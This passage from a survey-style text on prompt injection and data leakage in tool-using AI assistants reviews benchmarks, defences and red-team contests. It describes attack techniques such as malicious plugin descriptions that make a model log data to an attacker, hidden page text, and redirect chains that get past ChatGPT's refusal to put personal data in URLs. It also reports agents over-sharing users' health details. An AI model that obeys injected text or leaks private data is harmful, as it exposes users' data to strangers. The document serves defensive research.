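In the hotel example, the plugins are honest and the attacker is an outsider. A dishonest plugin developer has an easier job, because the model reads the plugin's tool descriptions anyway. Suppose a currency converter's description tells the model to look up the user's recent invoices and include them in one of the converter's text parameters. If the model complies, it gets the invoices from the mail plugin and sends them to the converter's developer. The developer doesn't need a planted web page or a separate way to send the data out, and relies on another plugin only for the private data. Researchers call this cross-tool harvesting.

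Zhao and colleagues consider attacks by dishonest plugins harder to carry out, because the user must first install the plugin. That may be true for careful users, but a single installation can expose data from everything else the user has connected. Dishonest plugins can also be hard to tell from careless ones. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined four plugin registries listing about 31,000 tools in total and found 18 servers with suspicious tool metadata. In five of these, the developers seemed to have made an honest mistake by writing descriptions that told the model to call other tools. For example, the description of a tool that lists emails told the model to use another tool to clear an email from the inbox. If a second mail plugin had a tool with a similar name, the model might call the wrong one.

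### Leaks without an attacker

A model can also give away private data while doing what the user wants. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks what the weather will be like near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The assistant sends the weather service the centre's name and street address. The service needs only the city and the date, but the centre's name lets the service's operator guess that the user has cancer.

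Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests containing personal details to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls included sensitive information that the tool did not need. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's anxiety and panic attacks. An explicit instruction to protect privacy reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o but only to 76% for Llama.

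Those are old models, but newer ones behave similarly. Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. They labelled each piece of data as suitable to send, suitable only with the user's confirmation, or unsuitable. The rate at which the models released data from the last two groups without asking was 0.81 on standard tasks and 0.77 on tasks with stricter limits. They completed 96% of tasks overall. A privacy instruction nearly stopped these releases, but it also cut task success to between 48% and 87%, depending on the model and the type of task.

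Both teams wrote tasks that made over-sharing easy, so their figures do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. They do show that completing a task successfully does not mean the data stayed where it should. Tool design contributes to the problem. Fu and Fu cite a count of 2,344 Actions for custom GPTs, 36.9% of which had at least one loosely defined text field, such as "notes" or "context", where a model can put almost anything.

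*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared the search terms that three OpenAI models used while shopping. The models kept health details out of their searches but revealed the user's tastes. One searched for a "luxury white noise machine" when the user needed help getting a baby to sleep. *SPILLage* attributes such leaks partly to agent software that gives the model a lot of personal information without separating what the task needs from the rest.

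An assistant can infer something sensitive by combining pieces of data that are not sensitive on their own. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant preparing an expense report. A bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a lunch. The contacts list identifies the lunch guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a question about non-compete agreements. The assistant works out that the user may be looking for another job and mentions it in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

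The researchers tested six models on 1,000 synthetic cases in which each tool's output was harmless alone but the combined outputs supported a sensitive conclusion. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the conclusion in 88.6%. The leak rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tools to 93.4% when it depended on five. The test counted a leak whenever the final answer stated or clearly implied the conclusion, regardless of who would read it. An answer that only the user sees may do no harm, so the leak rate measures how readily models draw and state such conclusions more than how often they reveal them to the wrong person. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on AI agents, leaks from combined outputs are among the least studied risks.

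### Why over-sharing is a privacy harm

The weather query is a privacy violation under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, even though the user typed the name of the cancer centre voluntarily, nobody stole it, and the weather service may never look at it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting it came from. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) says the norms for this movement cover whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it moves. Patients accept that a doctor may share their records with a specialist, but they would be dismayed if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

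In the weather example, the assistant sends information about the user to the weather company. People expect to give a weather service a location so that it can produce a forecast, but they do not expect to tell it where they are being treated for cancer. A user who tells the assistant this has not agreed to share it with everyone the assistant contacts. The disclosure is therefore harmful even without an attacker or proof that someone later misused the data.

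The theory also explains why a list of forbidden words would be a poor solution. The name of the cancer centre does not belong in a weather query, but a taxi company needs it to take the user there. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) tests for this by specifying which tools may receive each private fact. Someone still has to decide which tools those are, and the norms for assistants are new. Few people would defend giving a diagnosis to a weather service, but people may reasonably disagree about whether an assistant should give a hotel a guest's phone number without being asked. Benchmark scores therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

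### Approval plugin by plugin

Approving each plugin does not mean the user accepted the risk of combining them. The user agreed to let the assistant read mail and, separately, to let it open web pages. Together, these permissions can let the owner of any page the assistant opens search the mailbox, which the user was never asked to approve.

Hardy's story shows how a new permission can make a previously safe setup unsafe. The compiler's code for writing debugging notes was correct, he says, until Tymshare gave the compiler access to the system directory. Similarly, a user might connect a mailbox and later a web reader. The web reader gives strangers a new way to reach the mail, but the mail provider does not ask the user to approve access again. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a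 customer support system for everyday work. An instruction planted in any one of them could then extract data from all the others.

Nissenbaum made a similar criticism of online privacy policies in 2011. She argued that asking for consent one company at a time wrongly assumes people can understand everything relevant when they deal with each company. Better notices would not fix this, because a complete notice is too long to read and a short one omits the details that matter. Plugins have the same problem. A screen could explain the example assistant's four paths, but an assistant with five tools of each kind would have 125 paths.

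Asking the user before each action answers the objection better, because the user sees the combination as it happens. If the assistant asks whether to email a password-reset link to an unfamiliar address, most people will refuse. The protection is weaker when the outgoing step looks routine, such as opening a web page with a long URL, or when the user has turned off confirmation requests.

Nissenbaum points out that patients also sign consent forms for surgery without fully understanding them. This is reasonable because they trust the doctors' training, the licensing boards and the oversight behind the form. Plugin users have much less to rely on. Even after a thorough audit of each service, users would not know whether the plugins they have chosen are safe together.

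## Experiments on whether models tell instructions from data

The theft in the hotel example fails if the model treats the hotel's page only as material to read. Researchers call this instruction-data separation, meaning that the model carries out only its instructions and processes everything else as data. The inseparability theorem that Pant and colleagues proposed is about guarantees and doesn't cover how well a model can learn this separation in practice, which several teams have tried to measure and improve since 2024.

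### The SEP test

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, made the first attempt to put a number on separation. They give a model the same small request twice, once among its instructions and once inside the data, and compare the outputs. An ideal model carries out the request the first time and not the second. In their notation, g(instructions, data) is the range of outputs a model g might produce, s is a task, d is the data and x is the extra request, which they call a probe. The separation score is then

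sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D is any measure of how much two sets of outputs differ. If a model simply glued its instructions and data together, the two outputs would be the same and the score would be 0.

Nobody can compute this directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore look for a single telltale word. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch that bored everyone, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. The answer is "murder", which would hardly ever turn up in an analysis of a dull product launch. If the word appears, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. The practical version of the score is

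separation = (items where the word appears only when the probe is in the instructions) ÷ (items where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions)

The denominator excludes probes that the model fails to answer even when they are in the instructions. A second measure, utility, is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions.

The dataset, SEP (short for "Should it be Executed or Processed?"), has 9,160 items. The researchers wrote 30 types of task and 100 probes by hand and used GPT-4 to generate the rest of the text. They tested nine models. None had a dedicated slot for data, so the researchers put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message.

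The first scores ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's small Phi-3 to 73.2% for Google's even smaller Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored 20.8%. It answered about 7,600 probes when they were in the instructions, and about 6,000 of those again when they were in the data. Gemma-2B's high score is less impressive because its utility was only 36.7%. The researchers suspect that weaker models score well partly because they struggle to do two things at once.

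These scores are also too harsh, since developers train chat models to do what the user's message asks. When the researchers marked the two parts of the input and told GPT-4 not to obey anything in the data, its score rose to 95.3%, but it still answered about 400 probes that it should not have answered. The same approach raised the seven open models' average only from 37.5% to 52.6%. GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because it helped write the dataset.

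Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, brought separation in those seven models to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. In Llama-2 7B, separation reached 93.3% while utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. The model seems to have learned to skip odd requests wherever they appeared, rather than to notice where they came from.

SEP scores are weak evidence about the risk of data theft. The probes are harmless, each test is a single exchange, and the model has no tools. A model that answers the probe about crows does no damage and might even please the user, so a low score does not mean it would forward a password. A high score doesn't guarantee much either, because it is an average over fixed wordings, and an attacker needs only one wording that works. SEP also grades responses by searching for a telltale word. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues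 (2026) found this method unreliable, and counted an attack as successful only if two language models, asked three times each, classified it as successful every time.

### Newer models

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, a paper they have since updated, ran the SEP probes on newer models. They tried each probe in six fixed forms and counted a success for the attacker if any of the six produced the telltale word. This is a harder test than the original, so the results cannot be converted into separation scores. They also ran AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injected text tries to make an assistant call a tool for the attacker. In both columns, lower is better:

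| Model | SEP probe answered | AgentDojo attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98.9% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6% | 2.3% |

GPT-5 answered more stray questions than the older GPT-4o but almost never made the attacker's tool call. More reasoning did not help it on SEP, where the rate was 52.8% with reasoning off and 52.6% with reasoning set to high. One explanation is that developers have taught their models to recognise requests that look like attacks, and a question about crows does not look like one. The commercial products may also include hidden filters, so the table does not isolate what the models have learned. Still, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resisted this set of harmful requests even though they were far from fully separating instructions from data.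 An attacker might therefore still succeed with a harmful request that looks ordinary, such as forwarding an email.

### What role tags do inside a model

A model's outputs cannot show whether it misidentified a web page's text as the user's or identified the source correctly and followed the text anyway, so Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal states. They made five versions of each passage of ordinary web text, each wrapped in a different role tag (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool). Because the words were identical in all five versions, a classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. Given the internal state at any token of a new text, the trained classifier produces a probability for each role.

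The researchers applied these classifiers, called role probes, to 200 real conversations on each of four open models. When they put tool tags around text written by users, the probes still rated it 76% to 88% likely to be user text, depending on the model, and at most 20% likely to be tool text. A sentence on the hotel's page that is written like a user's message may therefore have much the same representation inside the model as a real user message. The paper also reports that a model can trust text that imitates its own reasoning, even when the text's tag indicates that it shouldn't.

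The researchers then tested whether the ratings predict theft. An assistant had to summarise a web page containing a command to send a private file to an outsider. They kept the command the same but placed it in 212 different contexts, some of which attributed it to the user. They made 1,000 attempts and sorted them into groups by how strongly the probe rated the command as user text. The command succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The link held even among the contexts that attributed the command to the user.

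This is good evidence that confusion about roles plays a part in real injections. It does not quite establish cause, because a wording that raises the rating might also make the injection work in some other way. The researchers' conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal states, seems too strong. Each probe measures the internal state only along particular directions, and a model could store the true source of the text along another. The four models were also fairly small, with between about 20 and 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

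There is some evidence that models internally represent the difference between instructions and data. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts designed to rule out shortcuts such as telltale words. In the standard model, a classifier could reliably separate instruction tokens from data tokens after several layers. The model may therefore represent the distinction but fail to use it.

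### Marking every data token

ASIDE makes the source harder to miss by building it into every token. When a word is part of the data, the software rotates its vector by 90 degrees. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers and changes each pair as follows:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

A pair such as (0.3, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.3). The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at a right angle to it, so the two are easy to distinguish. The rotation is fixed and adds no trainable parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to process the rotated vectors correctly.

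The researchers fine-tuned six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that included no attacks. For comparison, they gave the same training to standard versions that marked data with special tokens and an explanation in the prompt. ASIDE raised the SEP score by 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). It mostly preserved utility, though Mistral's fell on one of the two measures.

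Attack success rates also dropped, but less evenly. On one set of injections hidden in text, the average fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another set, built to differ from familiar attacks, the average fell only from 45% to 36%, and the rate rose slightly for Llama 2 7B. None of these attackers adjusted their wording to get around ASIDE.

When the researchers gave the injected words unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, the model followed them almost twice as often, so ASIDE's rotation causes some of the resistance. They also tested an older method, ISE, which adds a learned offset to data tokens instead of rotating them. ISE made the source perfectly readable at the first layer, as ASIDE did, but the signal faded in later layers and the SEP scores did not consistently improve.

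ASIDE has so far dealt only with single exchanges in which the software knows which text is data. An assistant with plugins goes through many rounds, and its earlier output, which may repeat text from a web page, becomes part of the context.

### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI has concentrated on training. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues there proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text by authority. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the current order as system, developer, user and tool, and they define the rule precisely. Start with the set B of all possible responses. Take the sources in order of rank, and let C be the set of responses that satisfy the next source's instructions. Then

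new B = B ∩ C, if at least one response is in both sets

new B = B, otherwise

Suppose the developer forbids sending email without permission, and the hotel's page contains an instruction to email a stranger at once. No response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the page's instruction. But if the page contains an instruction to mention the hotel's spa, no higher-priority instruction forbids it, so the formula allows the model to follow it.

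On this reading, the hierarchy requires less than instruction-data separation does. A model can classify the product review and also name the crows without breaking any higher-ranking instruction. This may be one reason GPT-5 did so poorly on SEP, although models trained on the 2024 set also learned to ignore unrelated tasks from lower-ranking sources. A thief can exploit this gap, because a request to include an extra detail in a web address may not conflict with anything the user or developer thought to write down.

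Teaching even this weaker rule is hard because models find shortcuts. A model that refuses whenever it sees the word "password" will pass many tests of secrecy but be useless to someone who needs a password that is not secret. Guo and colleagues built tasks that a short Python program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. They included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusals of these as failures. During training, a second model kept searching for lower-ranking messages that would make the model being trained break the rule.

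Training GPT-5-Mini on these tasks raised its average score for following the hierarchy across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of fixed prompt injections against agents, it resisted 100% of the attacks, up from 44%. Its score on an outside benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, rose only from 88% to 91%. The training also made the model a little less pleasant to use. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, o1, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

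The trained model scored perfectly on the internal test, but human attackers could still beat it. OpenAI hired 127 people to attack the models and paid bounties for success. They broke the rule in 36.2% of their tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and in 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version. These tasks came from the same families as the training data, so the results may overstate how well the trained model resists attacks on other kinds of tasks.

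*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates training examples for the hierarchy by pairing two conflicting text-processing instructions and running a Python program for each, which produces the right and the wrong response. The examples therefore do not depend on another model's judgement of which instruction should take priority.

### Learning to prefer the safe answer

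Academic researchers have mostly trained models on a simpler distinction, in which the model should ignore any instruction in text labelled as data. StruQ, which separated prompts from data with reserved tokens, trained the model to imitate good answers. *SecAlign* (2024) also showed it bad ones. Each training example consists of an input with an injected instruction, an answer that does the user's task, and an answer that does the injected task. Training raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second.

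When Chen and colleagues applied SecAlign to the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the success rate of attacks on SEP fell from 99.7% to 12.4%, but the model completed only 6.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 59.8%, and sometimes gave an empty response. The training examples had always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's request.

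Their improved version, Meta-SecAlign, places about half of the injections at the start of the data. It also uses good and bad answers that the model itself generated before the defensive training. The success rate of attacks on SEP fell to 4.0%, and the model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. When GPT-5 wrote the answers instead, attacks on SEP still succeeded 36.2% of the time, probably because the model was partly learning to copy GPT-5's style.

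One of their smaller tests comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring whether a model separates instructions from data. They put 804 commands in the data and asked the model to rewrite each one more concisely. The model fails if it either obeys the command or ignores it. The original Llama model rewrote 19.8% correctly, and Meta-SecAlign rewrote 78.9% correctly. So the training had not simply taught the model to ignore anything phrased as an order.

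These gains mostly disappear against an adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the particular defence. Peng and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defence and gave it ten tries at each of 1,024 SEP items. It succeeded on 94.0% of items against Qwen3.6-27B defended with Meta-SecAlign, and on 97.9% against the same model with no defence. With six fixed forms of attack, the success rate against Meta-SecAlign had been only 28.9%. A good SEP result can therefore be almost useless for predicting how a defence will fare against a persistent attacker. Even the fixed tests depend on details of the set-up, since Chen and colleagues reported a rate of 6.4% for their own version of Meta-SecAlign on the same base model.

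Peng and colleagues traced part of the weakness to answers that do both jobs, such as classifying the review and then naming the crows. A method that scores whole answers cannot tell the model which half was wrong. Their own method, SecOPD, scores each token. It lets the model answer an input containing an injection, then asks a frozen copy of the original model how likely each token would have been if the injection had not been there:

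score = log(probability without the injection) − log(probability with it)

The first probability comes from the frozen copy and the second from the model in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model in training gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 and then "murder" a probability of 0.5. The frozen copy, whose input leaves out the question about crows, gives them 0.9 and 0.001. The score for "negative" is 0, so training does not adjust its probability. The score for "murder" is about −6.2, so training lowers its probability sharply. A new attacking model trained against SecOPD succeeded on 9.0% of the items. The defended model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 92.8%.

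Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found a different flaw in Meta-SecAlign. Its training method measures progress against the original model's behavior on the same injected input, where the original model behaves badly. Suppose the original model gives the bad answer four times the probability of the good one. Once training has made the good answer twice as likely as the bad one, the ratio of good to bad is already eight times the reference ratio, and the pressure to improve further drops. SecPO instead uses the original model's behavior on the clean input as the reference. If the good answer was 100 times as likely as the bad one there, the trained model's ratio is still only one-fiftieth of the reference ratio, so the pressure to improve remains.

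SecPO also trains on much stronger attacks, choosing the best of up to 240 attempts for each example. An attacker allowed 800 attempts per AgentDojo task succeeded in 8.8% of tasks against the SecPO model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The researchers report that their 27-billion-parameter model was about as secure in this test as OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.5 and showed no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of general ability.

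These are large improvements on 2024, when fine-tuning a model to separate instructions from data made it much less useful. An 8.8% attack success rate is still a serious risk for a mailbox full of password-reset links, and both teams expect stronger attacks. The methods also depend on the application labelling untrusted text correctly. The SecPO paper gives an email from someone the user knows as an example of trusted input. Maria's message in the hotel example would therefore count as trusted, and the training would offer no protection if someone had broken into her account.

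## Experiments on how often agents with plugins leak data

Researchers measure data theft by testing agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The tests require working tools, private data and a way to send the data out, and researchers usually simulate all three.

### How a test bench works

A test bench for the hotel example would have a fake mailbox, a fake website and the user's request. The researchers would hide an instruction in the hotel's page and let the model make its tool calls as usual. A program would then check whether the user got the right answer and whether the password-reset link reached the attacker. The researchers can run the same test with many models, and without the hidden instruction for comparison.

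The benchmark *InjecAgent* (2024) has 1,054 test cases. In some, the injected instruction tries to make the agent use a tool that immediately harms the user. In the others, it tries to make the agent fetch private data and then send it to the attacker. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) used this benchmark and noted that a model may pick the attacker's tool even when nobody has told it to. Its tests therefore gave each model two extra tools, so that a random choice would less often look like a successful attack.

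AgentDojo, the benchmark on which GPT-5 almost never made the attacker's tool call, has 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security tests. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentDojo's three measures: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate. The first two matter because an agent that cannot use its tools properly will also fail to follow the attacker's instructions.

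### Personal data seen during a task

In AgentDojo's theft cases, the attacker's text points the agent directly to the data, such as a security code in an email. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether an agent would also leak data it had seen earlier in its task. They used AgentDojo's banking setting, which has 11 tools and 16 user tasks. They planted a message, disguised as an urgent request from the user, that asked the agent to email personal details to an outsider. Each of four versions asked for different details.

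The attack succeeded about 20% of the time against most of the six models, and 40% of the time against Llama-4 (17B). Success depended heavily on what the message asked for. When it didn't ask for the password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of cases. When it asked only for the password, every model except Llama-4 refused every time. Asking for the password along with one other detail worked better, but usually because the agent revealed the other detail. Only two models revealed the password, GPT-3.5 Turbo in three of the 16 tasks and Llama-4 in two. When the message asked for two other details as well, more of the models revealed the password.

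These models seem to have learned that passwords are sensitive without learning to check who is asking. They protected account balances and home addresses much less. The rates are rough because one task out of 16 shifts a result by more than six percentage points, and all six models are now old. In the paper's sample responses, the model states the balance in its reply, which is weaker evidence of theft than a sent email.

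The researchers then wrote 32 more banking tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. The attack success rate was about 15%, and was higher for tasks that retrieve account details than for tasks that move money. Two defences had stopped every attack on the first 16 tasks: a detector that scans tool output, and a prompt that repeats the user's request after each tool call. On all 48 tasks, no defence stopped every attack, and repeating the request lost most of its effect. The detector still worked well but made the agent much worse at completing its tasks.

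### A birthday in a web address

*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) tested attacks on ChatGPT itself instead of a simulated agent. The user asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page that looks harmless in a browser but contains hidden text. That text makes the user's request and the start of the page look like a worked example, so the attacker's instruction seems to be the real task. This succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72%) on ChatGPT 5.3. An older method, making the task appear already complete, succeeded in 4 of 136.

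Those figures count how often ChatGPT switched to the attacker's task, which does not by itself leak data. The team demonstrated a leak separately, on ChatGPT 5.2, using an invented birthday that they assumed the assistant would have in its memory. ChatGPT often refuses to put personal data in a web address, so the attacker's first page sent it to a second page with text designed to overcome the refusal. ChatGPT then requested a third address containing the birthday. The attacker's server logged all three requests within five seconds.

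The demonstration shows that a web reader and stored memories are enough for an attacker to steal data, without a mail plugin. The paper gives no success rate for the whole chain, which would also depend on how often the second page works. The attacker must guess roughly what the user will ask, though "summarise this page" is an easy request to guess. Yang and colleagues ran all their tests in Korean and found that small changes in tone affected the results.

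### A plugin that keeps a copy

An attack through a dishonest plugin was far more successful. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) assume that the user has switched on an attacker's MCP server alongside an honest one, such as GitHub's. One of the attacker's tool descriptions tells the model to finish each task by calling a logging tool. If the model complies, the user still gets an answer, but the model also sends the attacker the user's request, the honest server's name and response, and the assistant's reply.

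The researchers tested four models on 555 tasks across five honest servers, with five versions of the malicious description. GPT-5 could not produce valid tool calls for two of the servers, so its 0% there is not evidence of resistance. In the other 18 combinations of model and server, the model made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs. When it did, 77% to 96% of the four pieces of information arrived correctly. The rate at which models completed the user's task changed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of the 18 combinations, so a failed task would seldom have alerted users to the leak. The researchers also reproduced the leak in two real products, Cursor and Claude Desktop.

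GPT-5 called the logging tool every time on the three servers it could use, despite its excellent AgentDojo result. This is likely because tool descriptions are supposed to specify when and how to use a tool, and a logging step resembles ordinary company policy. With GPT-4o on GitHub tasks, a description that included only an instruction to use the logging tool worked at most 12% of the time. The best result rose to 67% when the description also specified when to call the tool, gave an official reason and described the step as mandatory.

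This resemblance also makes malicious descriptions hard to filter out. A detector flagged 91 of 100 malicious descriptions, but also 136 of 159 honest ones. Three other defences lowered the attack's success rate from 63% to between 55% and 60%. The attack depends on software that lets the model call the logging tool without separate approval. Hu and colleagues suggest requiring such approval whenever data passes from one server to another.

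### Attackers who adapt

All these experiments used attacks prepared in advance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Two of the 12 were designed against jailbreaks. For the rest, the team mainly used automated search: a language model proposes wordings, the software scores how close each comes to the attacker's goal, and the model varies the best ones. They also trained an attacking model by trial and error. The results for nine of the defences against prompt injection were:

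| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore them | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
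| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks from AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. In Alizadeh and colleagues' first 16 tasks, only prompt sandwiching and Protect AI's detector stopped every attack.

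Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why fixed test sets mislead. First, the sets are small, and developers often design a defence around known attacks, so it may learn to recognise little else. Second, new attacks will differ from old ones, because attackers have good reason to change them. In most of machine learning, a system that does well on familiar cases is still useful for those cases, but an attacker can avoid the attacks that a defence recognises.

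The percentages show what an attacker can achieve after a long search, not the chance that a single email works. The team deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and when testing detectors, it let the attacker see the detector's confidence score. Someone emailing a stranger gets no such feedback, but can often open an account with the same assistant and practise on it. The team also tested different defences on different models and benchmarks, so the table does not rank them.

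The team held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69% of them. The researchers still see some value in detectors, which are easy to add and block unsophisticated attacks.

### Public competitions

The largest tests with human attackers have been public contests run by the security firm Gray Swan with government institutes and AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, including some against every model in every type of scenario. The paper's main success rates are much higher because they are per session, and a session could include many attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1%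 of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For breaches of confidentiality, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later contest limited to indirect injection. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, give no sign of it in its final answer. Not every harmful action was a leak; in one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

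Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. Participants could read the conversation before writing the injection and knew which tool call to target, while an attacker without that information would have to guess both. Two other features of the experiment could lower the rates. Attempts that participants chose not to submit for judging counted as failures, and many attempts were early drafts of a better one.

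### One attempt and many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each email an attacker sends has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 emails all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The published results need sorting by number of attempts before anyone compares them:

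| Test | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attacks from the 2025 contest | 19 models | 20% to 60% of scenarios | Nearly all scenarios after 10, for most models |
| 2026 contest | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 scenarios, in about 19,600 attempts |
| 2026 contest | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 scenarios, in about 12,000 attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |

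The last row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the contest and 4.7% of the time in the benchmark. The contest rate is lower because it counts every participant's failed drafts, while the benchmark used attacks chosen for their strength.

The Opus 4.5 figures also show that attempts are not independent. If they were, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would become 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. One reason is that some scenarios are harder to break than others. Suppose half of all scenarios can never be broken and the other half break 2% of the time. The average rate is 1%, but the chance of breaking a randomly chosen scenario within 100 attempts is ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or 43%, compared with 63% if every scenario broke 1% of the time. The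 2026 contest fits this pattern. If participants had spread their attempts on Opus 4.5 evenly and every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke only 13.

Attackers also learn which attacks work and reuse them. In the 2026 contest, successes against several models came faster after participants had made a few thousand attempts, possibly because one participant had found a good approach and kept using it. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had first worked against, at least half worked again. So an attacker who needs hundreds of tries to find a working message may need only one or two to use it on the next victim.

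An attack message that works on one model can also work on others. Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore develop a message against the strongest assistant and use it against users of all the others.

### Whether a low rate is low enough

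Attack success rates have fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. On a general Gray Swan benchmark, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark. When GPT-5.2 was current, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's system card had no figures on how attack success grows under sustained attack.

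These results support the laboratories' case that the risk is becoming manageable. If the 15 attempts were independent, a 2.0% total would mean about 0.13% per attempt. An attacker might then need hundreds of messages to succeed against one person, and someone could notice any of the failed attempts. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is not conclusive, since a true rate of 2.3% would still produce that result one time in 20. Like every such figure, it also depends on how hard the testers tried.

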